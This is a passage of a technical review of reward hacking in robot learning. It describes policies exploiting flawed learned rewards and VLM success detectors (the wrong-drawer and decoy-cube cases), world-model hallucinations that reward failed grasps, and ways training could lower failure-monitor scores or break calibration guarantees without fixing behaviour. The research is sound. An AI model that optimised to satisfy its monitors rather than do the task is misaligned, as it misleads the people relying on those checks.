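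These trials show that the habit persists when a policy trained in simulation runs on hardware. They are weaker evidence of what would happen if the policy were trained on a real robot, where the camera images, the reward model's errors and the robot's early attempts would all be different.

The choice of scene also affects how far the result generalises. Before training, Luo and colleagues tried the starting policy eight times on each of twelve drawer layouts and picked the most successful layout among those with two to six successes. The chosen scene leaves plenty of room for improvement and contains a second drawer that is already ajar. If the starting policy had hardly ever touched the upper drawer, the reward would have had much less of that behaviour to amplify. And since these policies do a single task, the experiment doesn't test whether a VLA, which receives the instruction itself,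 would keep distinguishing between the drawers during training.

### Stacking the named cube, or the cube in the favoured position

In the stacking task, the robot must put the named cube, which is bright red, on a wooden block. The starting policy picks its cube mainly by position, and Robometer's scores were also biased by position. When the decoy was a slightly different red, Robometer gave higher scores to stacks made with the cube from the lower position, whether that cube was the named one or the decoy.

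In one arrangement, the decoy was in that lower position. Robometer's scores averaged 0.67 for stacks of the decoy and 0.55 for stacks of the named cube, and the share of attempts that stacked the decoy rose from 20% to 69% after training. Training on true success in the same arrangement eliminated these failures.

Luo and colleagues then swapped the two cubes, which put the named cube in the lower position. The named cube now scored 0.73 and the decoy 0.52. Training on Robometer's score eliminated wrong-object failures, as training on true success did. The same happened in a third arrangement, where the robot trained with both a near-red and a blue decoy. Task success reached 84% in one of these two arrangements and 88% in the other.

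In the swapped arrangement, the reward was higher for the position where the instructed cube happened to be. A team that tried only this arrangement would see an excellent success rate and no wrong-object failures, and would probably conclude that Robometer can tell the two red cubes apart. Good results from a learned reward are therefore hard to interpret unless someone also tests with the objects moved.

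### When success falls, or never arrives

On the drawer task and in the unfavourable stacking arrangement, the policy could still earn some reward by following the instruction. Other set-ups produced much worse results.

In the restricted set-up, training only adjusted how often the frozen policy used each of its 24 noise inputs. Optimising Robometer's score shifted use towards the highest-scoring inputs. After training, the robot opened the wrong drawer in at least 75% of attempts and succeeded in fewer than 10% in all five drawer runs. In one run, wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54 out of 64, while successes fell from 12 to 4. Training on true completion instead raised successes to 54 out of 64 with the same 24 inputs, so the frozen policy was already capable of doing the task.

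Wrong-object failures didn't increase with every reward or task. Luo and colleagues also tried LIV, an older model that scores how well the final image matches the instruction. Using it as the reward increased these failures in none of the six drawer runs, but in all four stacking runs when they tested the policy with a blue decoy. Across both tasks and both reward models, wrong-object failures increased in 11 of the 20 runs in the restricted set-up.

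Gumbsch and colleagues trained a policy on a simulated nut-assembly task, in which a robot picks up a nut and places it onto a peg. They gave the video so far to an off-the-shelf vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-8B, asked whether the robot had completed the task, and rewarded the policy when the output was "yes". The policy collected increasing reward over training, but its true success rate stayed at zero in all five runs.

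The model's outputs on expert demonstrations help explain why. Gumbsch and colleagues cut three successful demonstrations into clips that all began at the start and ended at successively later moments. The model's output was "yes" for 5.3% of the clips that ended before the nut was on the peg, and for only 0.6% of those that ended after. With the error rates from the previous section, *J* = 1 − 0.053 − 0.994, or about −0.05, so a reward like this is slightly higher on average for failure than for success. The false acceptances tended to come while the robot was still picking up the nut, and a policy that finds such a pose gains little reward by going further.

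Gumbsch and colleagues chose this experiment to make the problem visible. They queried the model at every timestep, rather than once at the end as in their other experiments, so a pose that it wrongly scored highly could be rewarded repeatedly within one episode. The clips also come from expert demonstrations, which may look quite different from the attempts of a policy in training, so *J* is only a rough guide to the reward the policy received.

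Robometer gave high scores to true successes on the drawer task, but on the nut task the vision-language model rarely classified a true success correctly, so the policy had no reward signal to guide it towards the peg.

### Rewriting the question

Gumbsch and colleagues tested a remedy, Demo2Reward, that leaves the vision-language model unchanged and rewrites its instruction. A second model receives the current wording, a labelled demonstration and some examples of wrong verdicts, and proposes a new wording. The system scores the new wording on all the clips, keeps it if the score improves, and repeats the process 100 times.

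The score is the share of failures rejected plus 0.01 times the share of successes accepted. Because that weight is so small, the search will give up many correct acceptances to avoid a few false ones, which fits the earlier argument that false acceptances usually do more harm. Always answering "no" also scores close to the maximum, so the search can settle on that. To avoid this, Gumbsch and colleagues run the search ten times and take the best result.

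When the robot had to put a can in a container, the model accepted 26.1% of unfinished clips and all finished ones with the original instruction. With the rewritten instruction, it accepted no unfinished clips and 68.8% of finished ones. On the nut task, the rewritten instruction lowered acceptance of unfinished clips from 5.3% to zero and raised acceptance of finished ones from 0.6% to 14.9%. These results come from the same clips that guided the search, so some of the improvement probably comes from overfitting.

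The new instructions still improved policies, raising success rates by up to 40% (presumably percentage points) across four simulated MetaWorld tasks, including the nut task. On pushing a mug under a coffee machine, the policy came close to one trained on true rewards, although even true rewards brought success to only about 60 to 80% at best on these tasks. The nut result doesn't quite show that the new instructions fixed the problem in the earlier demonstration, because the reward now came once per episode.

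Some of the rewritten instructions are strange. One describes a blue stick as red, apparently because the model's visual input is misread that way when the stick is next to the gripper. Another, for the task of closing a box with its cover, never mentions the cover. Its criteria are whether the gripper has lifted the box off the table and whether a green dot is visible on top. Policies trained with that wording still did about as well as those trained with the alternatives. But any behaviour that lifts the box and shows the dot would meet these criteria, and a stronger optimiser might well find a way to do that with the box open.

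The demonstrations also limit which errors the search can find. Every failure in the clips is a moment when a competent demonstrator hasn't finished yet. No clip shows somebody confidently opening the wrong drawer, so nothing in the clips pushes the search toward an instruction that rules out that error.

### Learned rewards that helped real robots

*Robometer* probably makes the strongest published case for learned rewards. It reports success rates 2.4 to 4.5 times those of the best baseline in its policy learning experiments, which include real robots. That is a large improvement for a model that needs no new reward engineering for each task. But a ratio to a baseline doesn't show how the policies compare with one trained on the true outcome, and a success rate doesn't distinguish a robot that misses the handle from one that opens the wrong drawer. Luo and colleagues' Robometer policies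 would also count as an improvement if judged by success rate alone.

According to Luo and colleagues, the Robometer paper showed that another model, RoboReward, gives high scores to rollouts in which the robot acts on the wrong object, and that these false acceptances reinforce the wrong behaviour during online learning.

RoboReward's record is mixed. Lee and colleagues reported successful policy learning with it, but Gumbsch and colleagues couldn't train a useful policy on it in any of their four MetaWorld tasks. They suspected that their rescaling of its scores was the problem, so they tried the raw scores and a yes-or-no version on two of the tasks, but neither worked consistently. Their best guess is that a model trained on footage of real robots transfers poorly to this simulator. Yet RoboReward did raise success in Luo and colleagues' simulated drawer task. One reason may be that the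 drawer policy already succeeded in one attempt in six, so the reward had some good behaviour to reinforce.

Gumbsch and colleagues report a result that is easier to interpret, from a real Franka arm that had to put a lid on a pot. The only reward was the vision-language model's output at the end of each attempt. After about 100 attempts, the policy trained with the rewritten instruction had a success rate 20% higher than the one trained with the original, and it matched a policy trained on true success. These results are averages over three runs on this one task.

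They counted a trial as a true success if the robot's hand was within 2.5 cm of a target point horizontally and 3.5 cm vertically. This measurement is independent of the reward model, so the comparison with the original instruction has some value. But it measures the position of the hand, not the lid, so a crooked lid could pass. So could a lid that the gripper was still holding, which the rewritten instruction explicitly forbids.

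VLMeg, the system in *Harnessing VLM in Embodied RL* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), queries its vision-language model more selectively. It first generates a video of the task going well from the current starting position, then compares every frame of the robot's real attempt with the video's final frame. If no frame is similar enough, the attempt earns no success reward and the system doesn't query the model. Otherwise, the system gives the model the most similar frame, the starting image and the generated final frame to determine whether the robot has completed the task.

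A small test on closing a tap shows the reason for this gate. When the arm's pose was close to that in the expert video, the model judged every success and failure correctly. When the pose was very different, it recognised only 20% of the successes and wrongly accepted 20% of the failures, which gives a *J* of zero. The gate is meant to limit the robot's reward to poses where the model's verdicts are informative. Providing the reference images also raised accuracy on the same task from 42% to 100%.

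Policies trained this way outperformed those trained with five other reward models, including Robometer and RoboReward, on 12 simulated MetaWorld tasks and three tasks with a real Franka arm. Liu and colleagues argue that models like Robometer can work well for improving a policy that already has some skill, but work poorly for training one from scratch. In the simulated tasks, success is presumably determined by MetaWorld's built-in check of object positions, which doesn't use the vision-language model. The real tasks have no such check, so the strength of that evidence depends on whether a person or an instrument judged the final state independently of the reward.

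The gate also takes the most successful-looking frame from the entire attempt, so a robot that briefly closes a tap and then knocks it open again could still receive the reward. VLMeg adds a second reward at every step for resembling the generated video, which the vision-language model doesn't verify. VLMeg still beat the alternatives, but these are the most likely places for an optimiser to find something to exploit.

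### What it means to satisfy the detector

The restricted set-up in the drawer task is good evidence that a policy can exploit a monitor without having a model of it. Training could change only 24 numbers, one for each noise input, and this trainable part received no camera image, instruction or score when choosing an input. It could not contain a useful model of Robometer. Yet in four of the five runs, the policy ended up opening the wrong drawer in more than 80% of attempts, because the inputs that led there had earned more reward.

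The fully fine-tuned policies have far more capacity and could in principle learn something about how the monitor works, but the drawer results don't require that explanation. Reweighting what the starting policy already did is enough to predict the direction of the changes. The policies never receive the monitor's score as an input, and on the real arm they kept opening the wrong drawer even though there was no longer any reward to gain.

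For these robots, "learning to satisfy the detector" therefore means that training made behaviors more or less frequent depending on how the detector scored them. There is no evidence that the policies represent the detector or aim to deceive it. The nut-assembly policy may have learned behavior outside its initial repertoire, but ordinary trial and error on a faulty reward can also produce that.

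## What changes when the rollouts being scored are imagined by a world model?

A world model is a learned simulator that predicts what a robot would observe next, given its current observation and a sequence of actions. The prediction can be video or a latent state, which is a compressed numerical description of the scene. Hou, Li and colleagues (2026) stress in *World Model for Robot Learning* that even a plausible prediction has little value for control unless it changes correctly when the actions change.

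Teams train policies inside world models mainly to save time on physical robots. Training runs like those in the drawer experiments need thousands of attempts, which would be slow on a physical arm that somebody has to reset after each one. Physics simulators are faster, but they are hard to match to a real scene and simulate contact and soft objects poorly. A world model learns from recordings instead. The one in *GE-Sim 2.0* (2026) generates 25 frames in 2.3 seconds on a single graphics processor.

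During training, the world model generates the frames that follow each chunk of the policy's actions, and the policy chooses its next actions from those frames. A monitor then scores the resulting video. In the drawer experiments, the monitor could misjudge an outcome, but the physics engine determined the outcome itself. Here the world model determines it, and because the world model is also learned, it can be wrong too.

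### One hallucinated grasp

*WoVR* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) shows a rollout in which the world model imagined a successful grasp while the real robot failed. The paper calls this kind of systematic mismatch a hallucination.

Suppose the task is to put a banana on a plate, and the policy closes the gripper slightly to one side of the banana. On a real table, the banana would stay where it is. But in most of the recordings the world model learned from, a gripper that closed near a banana may have picked it up, so the model draws the banana between the fingers. The model generates each new chunk of video from its own earlier frames, so the mistake persists and the banana moves with the gripper to the plate. The monitor scores the video as a success because the video does show the banana reaching the plate.

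Jiang and colleagues train with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which compares several imagined attempts from the same starting point and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The missed grasp, which the world model shows as a success, therefore scores higher than any attempt correctly shown as a failure, and the policy becomes more likely to close the gripper in the wrong place.

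A better monitor cannot fix this. Let *h* be the share of real failures that the world model draws as successes, and *g* the share of real successes that it draws as failures. Let *a* and *b* be the monitor's rates of false acceptance and false rejection, judged against what the video shows. An attempt that would really fail then earns the reward with probability

*h*(1 − *b*) + (1 − *h*)*a*.

With a perfect monitor, this is still *h*. The gap between the average rewards of real successes and real failures, which was *J* = 1 − *a* − *b* for a monitor alone, becomes

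(1 − *g* − *h*) · (1 − *a* − *b*).

If the world model and the monitor each score 0.8 on this measure, the combination scores 0.64. This assumes that the monitor's errors depend only on whether the video shows a success or a failure.

*h* also changes as the policy changes, because the policy's actions drift away from those in the world model's training data, where its predictions are most reliable. Jiang and colleagues saw this in LIBERO, where they could run the same policies in the original physics simulator. Success in the world model kept rising while success in the simulator lagged behind.

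### Monitor accuracy on recorded and generated video

The monitor's error rates also depend on whether the video is recorded or generated. *GE-Sim 2.0* includes a "world judge", a vision-language model that scores generated rollouts against the instruction. According to Wan and colleagues, its accuracy was eight points lower on generated rollouts than on recorded video of the same tasks. *GE-Sim 2.0* attributes the gap to artefacts from the world model, not to harder tasks. Objects in generated video can drift or disappear, which a monitor rarely encounters in camera footage.

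The rate of false acceptances, the more harmful kind of error, can also rise by more than overall accuracy falls. If half of the rollouts are failures and the whole eight-point drop comes from false acceptances, the false-acceptance rate rises by 16 points.

Even a monitor that performs well on generated video may be useless for judging the real outcome. A person who labels the imagined banana video can only record that the banana reached the plate, so the monitor and the label would agree. Wan and colleagues call the missing property outcome preservation, meaning that the imagined rollout succeeds or fails as the real execution would. The most direct test is to run the same actions on a robot from the same starting point. This uses some of the robot time the world model saves, but a sample of rollouts would be enough to estimate *h* and *g*.

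### Shorter rollouts and an updated world model

Prediction errors accumulate over a rollout, so one remedy is to have the world model generate less of it. WoVR, which Jiang and colleagues built, starts some rollouts from recorded frames near the point where the policy tends to fail. The world model then doesn't have to generate everything that leads up to the grasp. It also receives the rollout's first frame every time it generates a new chunk, which reduces drift in the scene. Partway through training, Jiang and colleagues run the improved policy in the real environment and train the world model further on the new rollouts.

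They tested these measures on two LIBERO task suites, starting from a policy that had learned from one demonstration per task:

| Version | Average success |
|---|---|
| Starting policy | 50.0% |
| World model trained on 1,500 rollouts from the starting policy | 75.8% |
| World model trained on 2,500 rollouts from the starting policy | 77.5% |
| 1,500 rollouts plus 1,000 from the improved policy, without keyframe starts | 79.7% |
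| Full WoVR | 82.5% |

The full version used the same number of rollouts as the third row, so replacing 1,000 old rollouts with new ones added 5 points. The keyframe starts added about 3 points. Most of the improvement came even without updating the world model, so hallucination limited the policy's learning but didn't prevent it. After the update, success inside the world model also tracked success in LIBERO more closely.

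The choice of monitor made less difference. When Jiang and colleagues replaced their small yes-or-no image classifier with a progress model built on Qwen3-VL, the policy learned faster at first but reached a similar final success rate.

The gains carried over to physical robots. Across three tasks on a Franka arm, with 30 trials each, WoVR raised average success from 51.1% to 80.0%. WMPO, an earlier method that also trains policies inside a world model, reached 64.5%. On the less precise AgileX Piper arm, success rose from 15.5% to 28.9%, compared with 18.9% for WMPO. WMPO uses a different video generator, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of the keyframes or the updates.

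### Training each stage of a long task

In *WoVR+*, Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) extend the keyframe idea to packing a phone into a box, a four-stage task that takes about 70 seconds. When their world model generated the whole task from the first frame, it increasingly overestimated how often the later stages succeeded. Its estimates were closer to the real rates when it started each stage from recorded observations. They therefore trained the policy on short rollouts of single stages, each with its own success detector.

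Every trained policy then attempted the full task on the real robot 20 times:

| Training | Closed the lid, of trials that reached that stage | Completed the task |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 6 of 7 | 30% |
| Full imagined rollouts, one reward at the end | 10 of 11 | 50% |
| Full imagined rollouts, a reward for each stage | 11 of 16 | 55% |
| Starts from one keyframe, as in WoVR | 10 of 10 | 50% |
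| Stage starts, in proportion to how often full rollouts reach each stage | 4 of 18 | 20% |
| Stage starts, equally often from each stage | 15 of 16 | 75% |

The last two versions used the same world model, detectors and rollout lengths and differed only in how much practice the policy got at each stage, yet one finished below the starting policy and the other performed best. Short rollouts from recorded states are therefore not enough by themselves to improve the policy, and some of the best version's advantage over full rollouts may come from extra practice at closing the lid rather than from fewer hallucinations. With 20 trials per policy, the difference between 75% and 55% could also be due to chance.

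On six other real-robot tasks, success rose from 39.2% to 55.8%, with 20 trials per task for each policy. Zhou and colleagues collected 120 real rollouts per task to build the world model and reward models, then trained the policy without any more robot data.

WoVR+ also changes how the policy explores. Reinforcement learning adds random variation to the robot's actions, and independent noise at every timestep makes the arm jitter in ways that can degrade the world model's predictions. WoVR+ instead applies the same random shift throughout a chunk of actions. On a simulated bottle task with random starting positions, this raised success from 70.7% to 91.8% after 50 updates, while independent noise reached 74.2%.

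### Reducing the reward for doubtful video

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *HaWMPO*, try to detect hallucinations and reduce the reward for them. Their detector takes eight generated frames, the actions that produced them, the current frame and the first frame of the rollout. It outputs a hallucination score *H* between 0 and 1. To create its training targets, they replay recorded actions in the world model and compare the results with the original video, using measures of visual similarity, depth, motion and image quality. The reward then becomes

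adjusted reward = (1 − α*H*) · original reward,

where α sets the strength of the penalty. At α = 0.3, a success with the worst possible hallucination score still earns 70% of the reward, while an honestly drawn failure earns nothing. GRPO also divides rewards by their spread within the group. If all the apparent successes in a group have equal rewards and equal hallucination scores, and the rest earn nothing, this division cancels the penalty completely unless the penalty removes the whole reward. The method therefore helps most when a group also contains a more faithful success to reinforce.

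The best α was 0.3 on two LIBERO task suites and 1 on the third. HaWMPO averaged 63.7% success across the three suites, compared with 48.7% for the starting policy and 60.9% for Chen and colleagues' reproduction of WoVR without world-model updates. They chose α separately for each suite, which may account for some of the 2.8-point lead over WoVR. Their WoVR reproduction also reached only 49.6% on the suite of object tasks, where Jiang and colleagues reported over 76% without updates, so differences in the training set-up matter more here than the choice between the two methods.

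On two tasks with a real G1 robot, HaWMPO succeeded in 32 of 40 trials, WoVR in 29 and the starting policy in 27. Chen and colleagues describe this as preliminary evidence.

The detector is another learned score, so a policy can gain reward by finding hallucinations the detector misses. A false grasp may be hard to detect if everything in the scene looks right except the object's position. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their training target is a proxy that doesn't guarantee physical validity.

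### Withholding reward when the video lacks evidence

World models can themselves exploit a monitor when developers train them with reinforcement learning. Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Reward as an Agent for Embodied World Models*, trained video generators using general-purpose video reward models and found that some generated clips scored well without showing the task done properly. In some of these clips, blur or shadows hid physical defects, while others had little motion or a simplified background. One clip with an obscured view scored 0.79 out of 1 for visual quality.

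Their alternative is an agent that first describes what happens in the video without access to the instruction, which reduces the risk of mistaking the desired behaviour for the observed one. It separately turns the instruction into a fixed list of requirements, then compares the two and re-examines disputed frames with the help of motion tracking. The reward combines scores for task completion (*T*), physical plausibility (*P*) and visual quality (*V*):

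(0.70*T* + 0.20*P* + 0.10*V*) · (0.5 + 0.5*P*).

Two rules override this formula. The reward is zero if the evidence establishes that the task failed, so good image quality cannot make up for a known failure. The reward is also zero if something essential isn't visible enough to verify.

If the video shows the wrong target, the agent caps *T* at 0.2. A clear, physically plausible video of the wrong drawer opening would still score 0.44, unless the agent also classifies it as an established failure. A partial attempt at the correct drawer, with *T* at 0.45, would score about 0.62.

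Li and colleagues report that the agent mistakenly gave positive rewards to fewer clips where the robot failed or the outcome couldn't be seen. They revised its prompts, tools and rules through 16 versions using 100 ordinary videos and 80 hacking or control videos. They caution that results on those videos don't establish how well the agent would work on new ones.

These experiments trained the world model, not a robot policy, which matters for the banana example. The rule against unverifiable content would withhold reward if the gripper hid the banana, but a hallucinated grasp can show all the evidence the agent requires. The plausibility check might detect a banana that jumps sideways into the gripper. If the world model generates a smooth grasp, the video contains no sign of the error, and someone has to run the actions on a robot to find it.

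## What happens when the score measures the policy's own uncertainty?

Some runtime monitors, such as SAFE, raise an alarm based on the policy's internal features or planned actions instead of video. Training a policy to keep the alarm score low might improve its behaviour, or it might change the features or probabilities used to compute the score without changing the behaviour.

A search found no robot policies trained on the scores of SAFE, VLA-FAIL or progress probes, three recent detectors of this kind. The closest evidence comes from two 2026 projects that trained policies using a simpler score, the policy's confidence in its own actions.

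### How the detectors compute their scores

SAFE takes a vector of features *e* from the policy's last layer at each timestep. A small network *g* turns the vector into one number, and the logistic function σ squeezes that number to between 0 and 1. The score at time *t* is the running total

s(t) = σ(g(e₁)) + σ(g(e₂)) + … + σ(g(e_t)).

Training pushes this total towards *t* on failed rollouts and towards zero on successful ones. A second version replaces the total with a recurrent network that outputs a number between 0 and 1 from the features so far. In *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026), Park, Li and colleagues object to the training labels because every step of a failed rollout counts as a failure, including the competent steps before anything went wrong.

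SAFE's average of 78 on unfamiliar tasks, given earlier, is an AUROC, the percentage chance that a randomly chosen failure scores higher than a randomly chosen success. The running-total version's results in *SAFE* ranged from 73 to 85%, depending on the policy and simulator. Liu, Qing and colleagues (2026) retested the running-total and recurrent versions in *ReAP* using balanced accuracy, which averages the share of failures that trigger an alarm and the share of successes that don't. Both versions reached about 87% on a policy called π0. On OpenVLA, which outputs actions as discrete tokens, the running-total version reached 69% and the recurrent version only 53%.

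VLA-FAIL needs no failed rollouts. Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-FAIL*, combine two scores, one of which measures how unusual the policy's features are. For each step of a planned action chunk, they compute

d = (f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ),

where *f* is the feature vector, μ is its average over the policy's training data and Σ is its covariance there. If the features were uncorrelated, *d* would simply count how many standard deviations each one lies from its average, square those numbers and add them up. The score is the largest *d* in the chunk.

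The other score measures how much the plan changes. Consecutive plans overlap, because the robot replans before finishing a chunk. For each overlapping step and each axis of the hand's position, the score takes

|old planned position − new planned position| / range of movement in the new plan,

then averages these values and smooths the result over time. A disagreement of 1 cm therefore counts ten times as much when the hand is about to move 2 cm as when it is about to move 20 cm. VLA-FAIL raises an alarm if either score crosses its threshold.

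Seligmann and colleagues report the area under the precision-recall curve, which is high when a detector catches most failures and few of its alarms are false. VLA-FAIL scored between 0.63 and 1.00 across six real-robot tasks and two policies. A detector that raised alarms at random would score about the share of rollouts that failed, so some of the high scores may partly reflect policies that failed often.

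Progress probes estimate how far through the task the robot is. Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Probes P²*, fit a linear function to the features of a VLA called π0.5. On a successful demonstration of length *T*, the function's target at time *t* is the fraction of time remaining, 1 − *t*/*T*. At runtime, the score is

predicted fraction remaining − (1 − t/μ_T),

where μ_T is the average length of a successful demonstration. If successes take 200 steps on average and the probe's output at step 100 is 0.8, the score is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3, and the robot is behind schedule. In simulation, AUROC was 91% for whole rollouts and 79% for individual timesteps. On a real Franka arm, Bhardwaj and colleagues report 78% for timesteps, although their figures for the six separate tasks average only 72%.

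### How a score can fall while the task still fails

Policies that nobody has trained on these scores already take wrong actions with high confidence. *CalVLA* (Godwin, 2026) measured OpenVLA's confidence in each action as the lowest probability among the action's seven tokens. Low confidence predicted failure with an AUROC of 45%, so the policy was at least as confident when it failed as when it succeeded. *SAFE* also found OpenVLA's token probabilities close to useless for predicting failure on unfamiliar tasks, at 50 to 54%, and Park and colleagues got 49 to 53% balanced accuracy from similar scores.

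Confidence predicts success better for other policies. Token probabilities reached 58 to 69% on π0-FAST in the SAFE experiments. Chen, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Trust Your Instincts*, analysed 2,000 rollouts from OpenVLA-OFT, a variant of OpenVLA, and found that more confident rollouts succeeded more often. How well confidence predicts success therefore seems to depend heavily on the policy.

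Even where confidence is informative, a policy can become more confident without changing its actions. Suppose its network gives two possible actions raw scores of 1 and 0. The usual conversion to probabilities gives the preferred action 73%. If training multiplies both raw scores by five, that probability rises to over 99%, but a robot that always takes the most probable action behaves as before. The example doesn't show how often training would do this.

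A detector has also scored failures as normal in practice. When a real robot had to pour coffee beans into a bowl, the progress probe's AUROC for timesteps was 26%, meaning that failing moments usually scored lower than healthy ones. Bhardwaj and colleagues suggest that the policy's features may barely change when beans spill, because spills can happen by chance during ordinary actions and take up little of the image. The 26% figure is very uncertain because it comes from only 20 rollouts. A probe trained on other tasks reached 84% on this one.

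Smooth motion towards the wrong object is a more speculative problem for VLA-FAIL. Seligmann and colleagues acknowledge that their detector can miss failures with consistent features and actions, such as confidently stopping or ignoring the instruction, but they don't report how often this happens. If a robot headed steadily for the upper drawer, its successive plans would agree, and its features might also look ordinary if the training data contained plenty of drawers. If a robot planned to stay still, its plans would not disagree at all.

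The other routes are inferences from the formulas. SAFE's running total can only grow, so anything that ends the rollout early, including a false signal that the task is complete, keeps the total low. The progress probe's score falls when the robot appears to be ahead of schedule, so quickly moving the arm into a pose typical of the end of the task might lower the score even if the gripper is empty.

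Training could also change the features that a detector relies on. VLA-FAIL takes its features from just before a final linear layer that converts them into actions. If there are 1,000 features and an action has 7 numbers, the features can change in at least 993 independent directions without affecting the action. Training could move them along these directions towards the average of the training data, which would lower the score without changing what the robot does. SAFE's classifier has a related weakness, because further training can move the policy's features away from the ones the classifier learned from.

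This drift would be most direct if developers added the detector's score to the training loss and backpropagated through it. If they used the score only as a reward, standard reinforcement learning would change how often the policy took each action, and the features would shift as a side effect. A separate visual monitor can also perform poorly on an improved policy's rollouts, but training the policy doesn't change how that monitor processes an image.

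### Training on confidence

The reweighting formula from earlier shows what rewarding confidence would do. Let the reward for a rollout be the logarithm of its probability under the starting policy, ln π₀(τ). The best policy is then

π\*(τ) = π₀(τ)^(1 + 1/β) / Z.

Raising probabilities to a power greater than one makes common rollouts more common and rare ones rarer. Suppose a policy has only three possible rollouts, and it opens the correct drawer in 60% of attempts, the wrong drawer in 30% and neither in 10%. At 1/β = 2, the shares become about 89%, 11% and under 1%. If the policy had started by opening the wrong drawer in 60% of attempts and the correct one in 30%, its success rate would have fallen from 30% to 11%. Real policies can fail in many slightly different ways, so the most common kind of outcome may not include the most probable rollout, but the reward still favours whatever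 the policy was already likely to do.

Chen and colleagues built T²VLA to improve VLAs in this situation, with no outside signal of success. They state that raw confidence was inadequate as a reward for stable training, so they use it to choose examples instead. Within each batch, the most confident rollout for an instruction becomes a temporary expert, and the system also keeps the five most confident experts from the current and earlier batches. The reward for every rollout is its similarity to these experts. To calculate it, the system aligns two paths of the robot's hand, allowing for differences in speed, and computes

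similarity = 1 / (1 + total distance between the paths / length of the longer path).

On simulated benchmarks, T²VLA raised average success to 97.2% for policies with discrete actions and added over 20 percentage points on continuous-action and two-armed tasks. Chen and colleagues report that the method came close to matching training on true success. These results are good evidence that confidence can be useful in training, at least when confident rollouts usually succeed.

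T²VLA's reward never measures what happened to the object. A gripper that closes beside a drawer handle and pulls would follow almost the same path as one that opens the drawer, so the two would earn similar rewards. If the most confident rollout opened the wrong drawer, T²VLA would reward other attempts for resembling it. That rollout would also stay among the stored experts until five rollouts with higher confidence replaced it. These failures are inferred from the method, and success rates on standard benchmarks don't show how often they happen.

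Godwin works in the opposite direction, using true outcomes to make confidence more informative. His method pairs a moment from a successful rollout with one from a failed rollout of the same task at about the same fraction of elapsed time. If *c₊* and *c₋* are the policy's average confidence across its seven tokens at those moments, the loss is

max(0, 0.2 − c₊ + c₋)².

The loss is zero once confidence in the successful rollout exceeds confidence in the failed one by at least 0.2. After training on 11,378 pairs, the AUROC of the least-certain-token score rose from 45% to 73%. The policy's success rate on 100 simulated test attempts fell from 58% to an average of 55% across three training runs, a drop that could easily be due to chance. One possible cause is that the loss lowers confidence in some correct actions, since a failed rollout can contain many of them.

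Godwin also trained a simple linear classifier on the features of the unchanged policy. It reached 64%, compared with 74% for the adapted policy when scored by the average confidence used in the loss, but the difference was too uncertain to establish that either was better. The classifier has the practical advantage of not changing the robot's behaviour. Neither experiment tests confidence as a reward, because the training used labels of what really happened.

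### What a 5% false-alarm guarantee covers

SAFE and VLA-FAIL set their thresholds by conformal prediction. In its simplest form, the method uses only each rollout's highest score. Suppose a team has 99 successful calibration rollouts and will accept false alarms on 5% of successes. It sorts the 99 highest scores and sets the threshold at the 95th smallest.

A new successful rollout brings the total to 100. If it comes from the same pool, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking. It exceeds the threshold only if it ranks in the top five, so the chance of a false alarm is 5%. With 19 calibration rollouts, the minimum for a 5% target, the threshold would be the highest score among them.

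The 5% is an average over possible calibration sets, so the rate for a particular set of 99 will often be a couple of points higher or lower. SAFE's threshold varies during the rollout, but its guarantee takes the same form. For VLA-FAIL, thresholds that each allowed 5% false alarms could together allow up to 10%, because either score can trigger the alarm.

This calculation uses no failed rollouts, so detectors with the same false-alarm rate can miss very different shares of failures. Bhardwaj and colleagues compared several detectors in simulation at a 5% false-alarm rate. By the end of the rollout, the two versions of SAFE had detected 77% and 72% of failures, the progress probe 64%, and Robometer without further training 33%.

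### Why training or filtering breaks the guarantee

The ranking argument requires the old and new rollouts to be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them would not change their joint probabilities. A change of task alone can violate this requirement. SAFE calibrates its threshold on familiar tasks and then tests it on unfamiliar ones, where the guarantee can fail, as Wan and colleagues point out.

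Filtering rollouts by the score also makes the score unable to detect the failures that remain. Suppose a detector raises alarms on 5% of 100 successes and 70% of 100 failures. A team that keeps only the rollouts without an alarm has 95 successes and 30 failures. This set has a higher share of successes than the original, but the same detector at the same threshold would raise no alarms on it, so the detector would appear to have no false alarms while missing all 30 failures.

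Another problem is that recalibrating on the filtered successes would set the threshold too low. The highest-scoring 5% are missing, so a new threshold that excludes the top 5% of the rest would fall at about the 90th percentile of the original scores. On fresh, unfiltered successes from the same policy, it would raise false alarms nearly 10% of the time, about twice the target.

Training the policy shifts the scores of new rollouts relative to the old ones. If ordinary fine-tuning moves the features of successful rollouts into a region the detector associates with failure, false alarms can rise far above 5%. If training lowers the scores of successes and failures alike, false alarms may fall below 5% while more failures score below the old threshold and go undetected, so a team that checked only false alarms would see an improvement.

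Wan and colleagues cite *SAFE* to support their claim that calibration weakens under such training. But the experiments in *SAFE* use frozen policies, so the claim is a deduction from exchangeability, and the size of the effect on a robot is unknown.

Continuous recalibration can restore part of the guarantee. One simple scheme raises the threshold by 0.95 of a small step after each false alarm and lowers it by 0.05 of that step after each success without an alarm. These changes balance when 5% of successful rollouts trigger an alarm, which is the target rate. The scheme requires the team to keep measuring which rollouts actually succeeded.

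According to Wan and colleagues, the guarantee from such methods is asymptotic. It applies to the average over a long run, and false alarms can be well above 5% for a while after each policy update. Recalibration also can't recover a distinction that training has removed from the scores. If successes and failures had the same score distribution, a threshold with 5% false alarms would catch only 5% of failures.

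## What happens when a monitor decides which rollouts become training data?

A team can train on a monitor's verdicts without using them as a reward. In filtered imitation, the team runs the policy, keeps the rollouts that the monitor accepts, trains the policy to imitate them, and repeats. The robot produces its own demonstrations, which people would otherwise have to record by steering the arm. But if the monitor accepts a failed rollout, the policy is trained to imitate that failure too.

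### Three rounds of filtering

Suppose a robot has to put a cube in a tray. Its policy succeeds in 36% of attempts, and the monitor accepts all of these. Another 44% are obvious failures, such as a cube dropped far from the tray, and the monitor accepts 5% of them. The remaining 20% are hidden failures, such as a cube that the gripper still holds just above the tray floor, and the monitor accepts 90% of them. Suppose also that the retrained policy produces successes, obvious failures and hidden failures in exactly the same proportions as the accepted attempts.

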